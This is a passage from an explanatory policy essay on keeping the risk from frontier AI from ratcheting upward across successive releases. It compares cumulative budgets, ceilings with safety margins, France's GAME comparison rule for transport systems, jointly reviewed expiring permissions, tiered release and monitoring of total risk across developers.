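A cumulative budget counts every increase, including those that have become part of a moving baseline. If availability starts at 100 and the budget is 15, three permissions that each add 5 take it to the limit of 115. The regulator then refuses a fourth, even though it also adds only 5, because it would take availability to 120. The American limits on increases in air pollution use the same method.

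After the outside release, the three earlier permissions no longer affect availability, since people can get an item at 140 anyway. An applicant could reasonably ask the regulator to return the 15 points those permissions used. If it agrees, three more permissions take availability to 155. The budget keeps availability at 140 only if the regulator never returns spent points. A budget that renews every year is also a weak limit, because 15 points a year would take availability from 100 to 250 in a decade.

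How to share a budget depends on the kind of risk. Two companies that both release at 105 have together used 5 points if only the best tool matters, but 10 if risk adds up with exposure. A regulator that divides a 15-point budget equally among three companies may therefore be stricter than it needs to be if only the best tool matters, because all three could release at 115 without exceeding the total.

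*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a choice of this kind in American rocket launches. The industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million on each of the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. It replaced them with a limit of 100 in a million on all three combined. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed the old rule because of the debris, but it passes the new one with a total of 70. Combining the limits lets engineers put their effort where it reduces total risk the most, but they need to estimate all three risks in a common unit.

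### Ceilings on total risk

A ceiling stops the ratchet at a chosen level, whoever caused the earlier increases. In the example, the regulator refuses anything above 120, so it grants the first four permissions but not the fifth. After the outsider's release, refusing an item at 130 does little good if risk depends only on the best tool available. If risks add up, the ceiling is a much better guide, because each new item raises a total that is already too high.

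Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made an early case for limits of this kind in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In 2024, AI companies were setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities but, unlike older industries, didn't seem to have clear limits on how likely and severe a harm could be. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

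Their most relevant argument for this problem is that a company should set its risk limit before seeing its risk estimate, because afterward it has a strong incentive to accept the result. With a limit already in place, it can't justify a fifth increase in risk by pointing to the fourth. Limits on harm also let a company compare its efforts against cyberattacks with its efforts against biological weapons. If it uses a separate capability threshold for each, it might allow very different amounts of risk without knowing it.

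They also took the objections seriously. Besides the lack of data on rare catastrophes, the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, too. In one survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries.

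Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would use its limit on harm to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without more safeguards, and then mostly test for those capabilities. This compromise is workable because a capability threshold doesn't have to move when a competitor crosses it. For existing dangers, they usually preferred to limit increases in risk, but such a limit works as a ceiling only if the baseline is fixed. Allowing an increase of at most 5 over a moving baseline produced the figure of 165.

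Marta Ziosi and her co-authors report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often leave out the safety margin that Europe's Code of Practice requires. A margin guards against measurement errors. If the ceiling is 120 and readings can miss the true score by up to 3 points, an item with a true score of 123 can pass when there is no margin. If the company only accepts readings up to 115, no item with a true score above 118 can pass.

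Ziosi and her co-authors also ask what a ceiling on overall risk should include. A model might raise the risks of economic damage, mass death and discrimination by amounts that nobody can express in one unit. Companies usually judge each danger separately, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They also list the build-up of risk across developers as an unsolved problem, and leave the solutions to others.

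Another weakness of a ceiling is that applicants can use up all the room below it. Many industries therefore set two limits. An activity above the upper limit can't go ahead. Between the two, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With an upper limit of 120, an applicant at 112 would still have to add a cheap safeguard that brought its item down to 106.

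### A comparison that tightens

A duty to be stricter than a comparator leaves no tolerance to accumulate, but its effect depends on the comparator. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a less careful competitor, so its comparator is the weaker party. Under such a rule, the limit in the table jumps from 99 to 139 when the outsider releases. Items at 139 add nothing to availability if only the best tool matters. But if harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, ten products slightly safer than the worst one could still do a lot of damage.

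The European transport rule GAMAB, "globally at least as good", makes the safer systems the standard. French law applies it to metros, tramways and similar systems under the name GAME, "globally at least equivalent". The official guide is *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for lifts and guided transport. An earlier edition dates the duty to a decree of May 2003.

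A builder can show that a new system is safe enough by following current good practice, by comparing it with an existing system, or by analysing the risks directly. The comparison is available only where no suitable rules of good practice exist, and it comes with conditions:

- The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. STRMTG prefers one that opened recently.
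- It must be comparable in function and operating conditions, so a builder should compare a tramway with a tramway.
- The builder must identify where good practice has advanced since the reference system's design, and either follow the newer practice or justify each difference.
- State inspectors must accept the reference.

If engineers agree on better door sensors, the builder of the next tramway must include them or explain why not, even if no existing line has them. The baseline can therefore tighten before anyone has built a safer system. STRMTG also says that matching an unsatisfactory system can't justify opening a new one. A project's requirements stop changing once the builder has settled how to demonstrate safety, so the builder doesn't have to redesign a half-built metro.

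STRMTG also refuses to count the safety gained when people leave their cars for the new line, because doing so would inevitably make future systems less safe. A purely counterfactual test would count those gains. If a tramway causes one more death than an ordinary tramway but keeps enough drivers off the road to prevent three, opening it saves two lives. GAME may still require a safer design, and if that design is too expensive to build, people may keep driving.

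The word "globally" allows some trade-offs. For example, a builder can offset a weakness in one part of the system with another part or with stricter maintenance. But it can't offset a higher risk of derailments or fires with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. STRMTG also warns that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole and asks builders to use few reference systems. The ASR XL hip, which combined features from different predicates, illustrates why.

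AI developers would find the rule hard to copy. They replace models within months, so a reference with a two-year record would often be a much weaker model, and two years without an accident provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. A model with new abilities also isn't comparable with its predecessors. When a French builder has no suitable reference, it must analyse the risks directly and show that the system meets a safety goal set in advance. Under the same requirement, AI developers would again have to estimate total risk in the cases that matter most.

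### Expiry works only if the reviews are joint

Permissions that expire give the regulator a chance to lower the baseline again. But if the regulator reviews the ten permissions at the end of the example one at a time, it will renew them all. Without the item at 165, people could still get the one at 160, so the top item adds only 5 points and passes. The other nine also pass, since they add nothing while the item at 165 is on sale.

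The regulator has to compare the world with all ten items to the world with none. Without them, availability would be 140, so it can keep every item up to 145 and withdraw the four above that. A joint review just before the outsider's release would have been stricter, leaving only the item at 105.

This takes more work than an ordinary renewal, and companies that relied on their permissions will object. It also can't remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In that case, a review at the end leaves availability at 165, though it could still lead the regulator to refuse the next item.

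### Releasing models in tiers

Tiered release is meant to keep a permitted item from becoming available to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety, rather than because someone has already published a similar one. A frontier model above the safety threshold might go only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank health records do, or stay in an isolated environment where researchers can use it without getting the weights.

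*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai, defines three zones. Green allows full release, yellow requires restricted or gradual release, and red suspends release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

Suppose the first five items in the example go only to vetted users. Those users can reach 125, but public availability stays at 100, and the regulator compares the next public release with 100. After the outsider's release at 140, the regulator could open the five items to everyone without raising public availability. Vetting delays some benefits but prevents 25 points of drift until then.

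This depends on keeping the restricted items restricted. If 100 users each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent. A hosted service lets them use the model without receiving the weights. If every staged release ends with publication after a fixed wait, the stages only slow the ratchet. The last stage needs its own test against a limit that earlier releases haven't loosened.

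Concordia AI and Z.ai offer a partial safeguard. They set red lines for particular dangers and warn that small increases over successive releases can compound. But the amount of scrutiny they recommend depends on the best closed models. An open model that scores 125 would get the most intensive evaluation if the best closed model scored 115, but only a light one if the closed model scored 160. The open model is equally capable in both cases, but the light evaluation could more easily miss that it had crossed a red line.

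They also ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. In their framework, that threshold depends partly on how much harm society can withstand, and a change in that is a sounder reason to move the threshold than a competitor's latest release. Better defences could justify a looser threshold, whereas a series of releases that outpaced the defences would call for a tighter one.

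### Adding up the risk from every developer

Monitoring changes nothing in the table because it gives nobody the power to refuse. But ceilings, budgets and joint reviews all depend on someone measuring the total and working out its causes. By the end of the unprotected sequence, availability has risen 65 points, 40 because of the outsider and 25 because of the regulator's permissions. If a monitor reported only the total, the regulator wouldn't know whether to change its own rule or negotiate with the outsider.

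Risk estimates from individual companies' reports, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, can't simply be added together. Suppose three companies each estimate a 5 percent chance that their models will contribute to a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14 percent. If all three estimates refer to the same attack, which any of the companies' models would make possible, the chance could still be 5 percent. Someone who can see all three analyses has to determine which case applies.

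Some of that information is secret. *Beyond the Binary* suggests pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies, so that the institutes can use classified evidence about attackers and publish guidance without exposing weaknesses. For open models, Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest watching modified versions on public websites and using abuse of similar hosted models as an indirect sign of how people use downloaded ones. They accept that this leaves gaps, since a developer can't see what people do with a model they run on their own machines.
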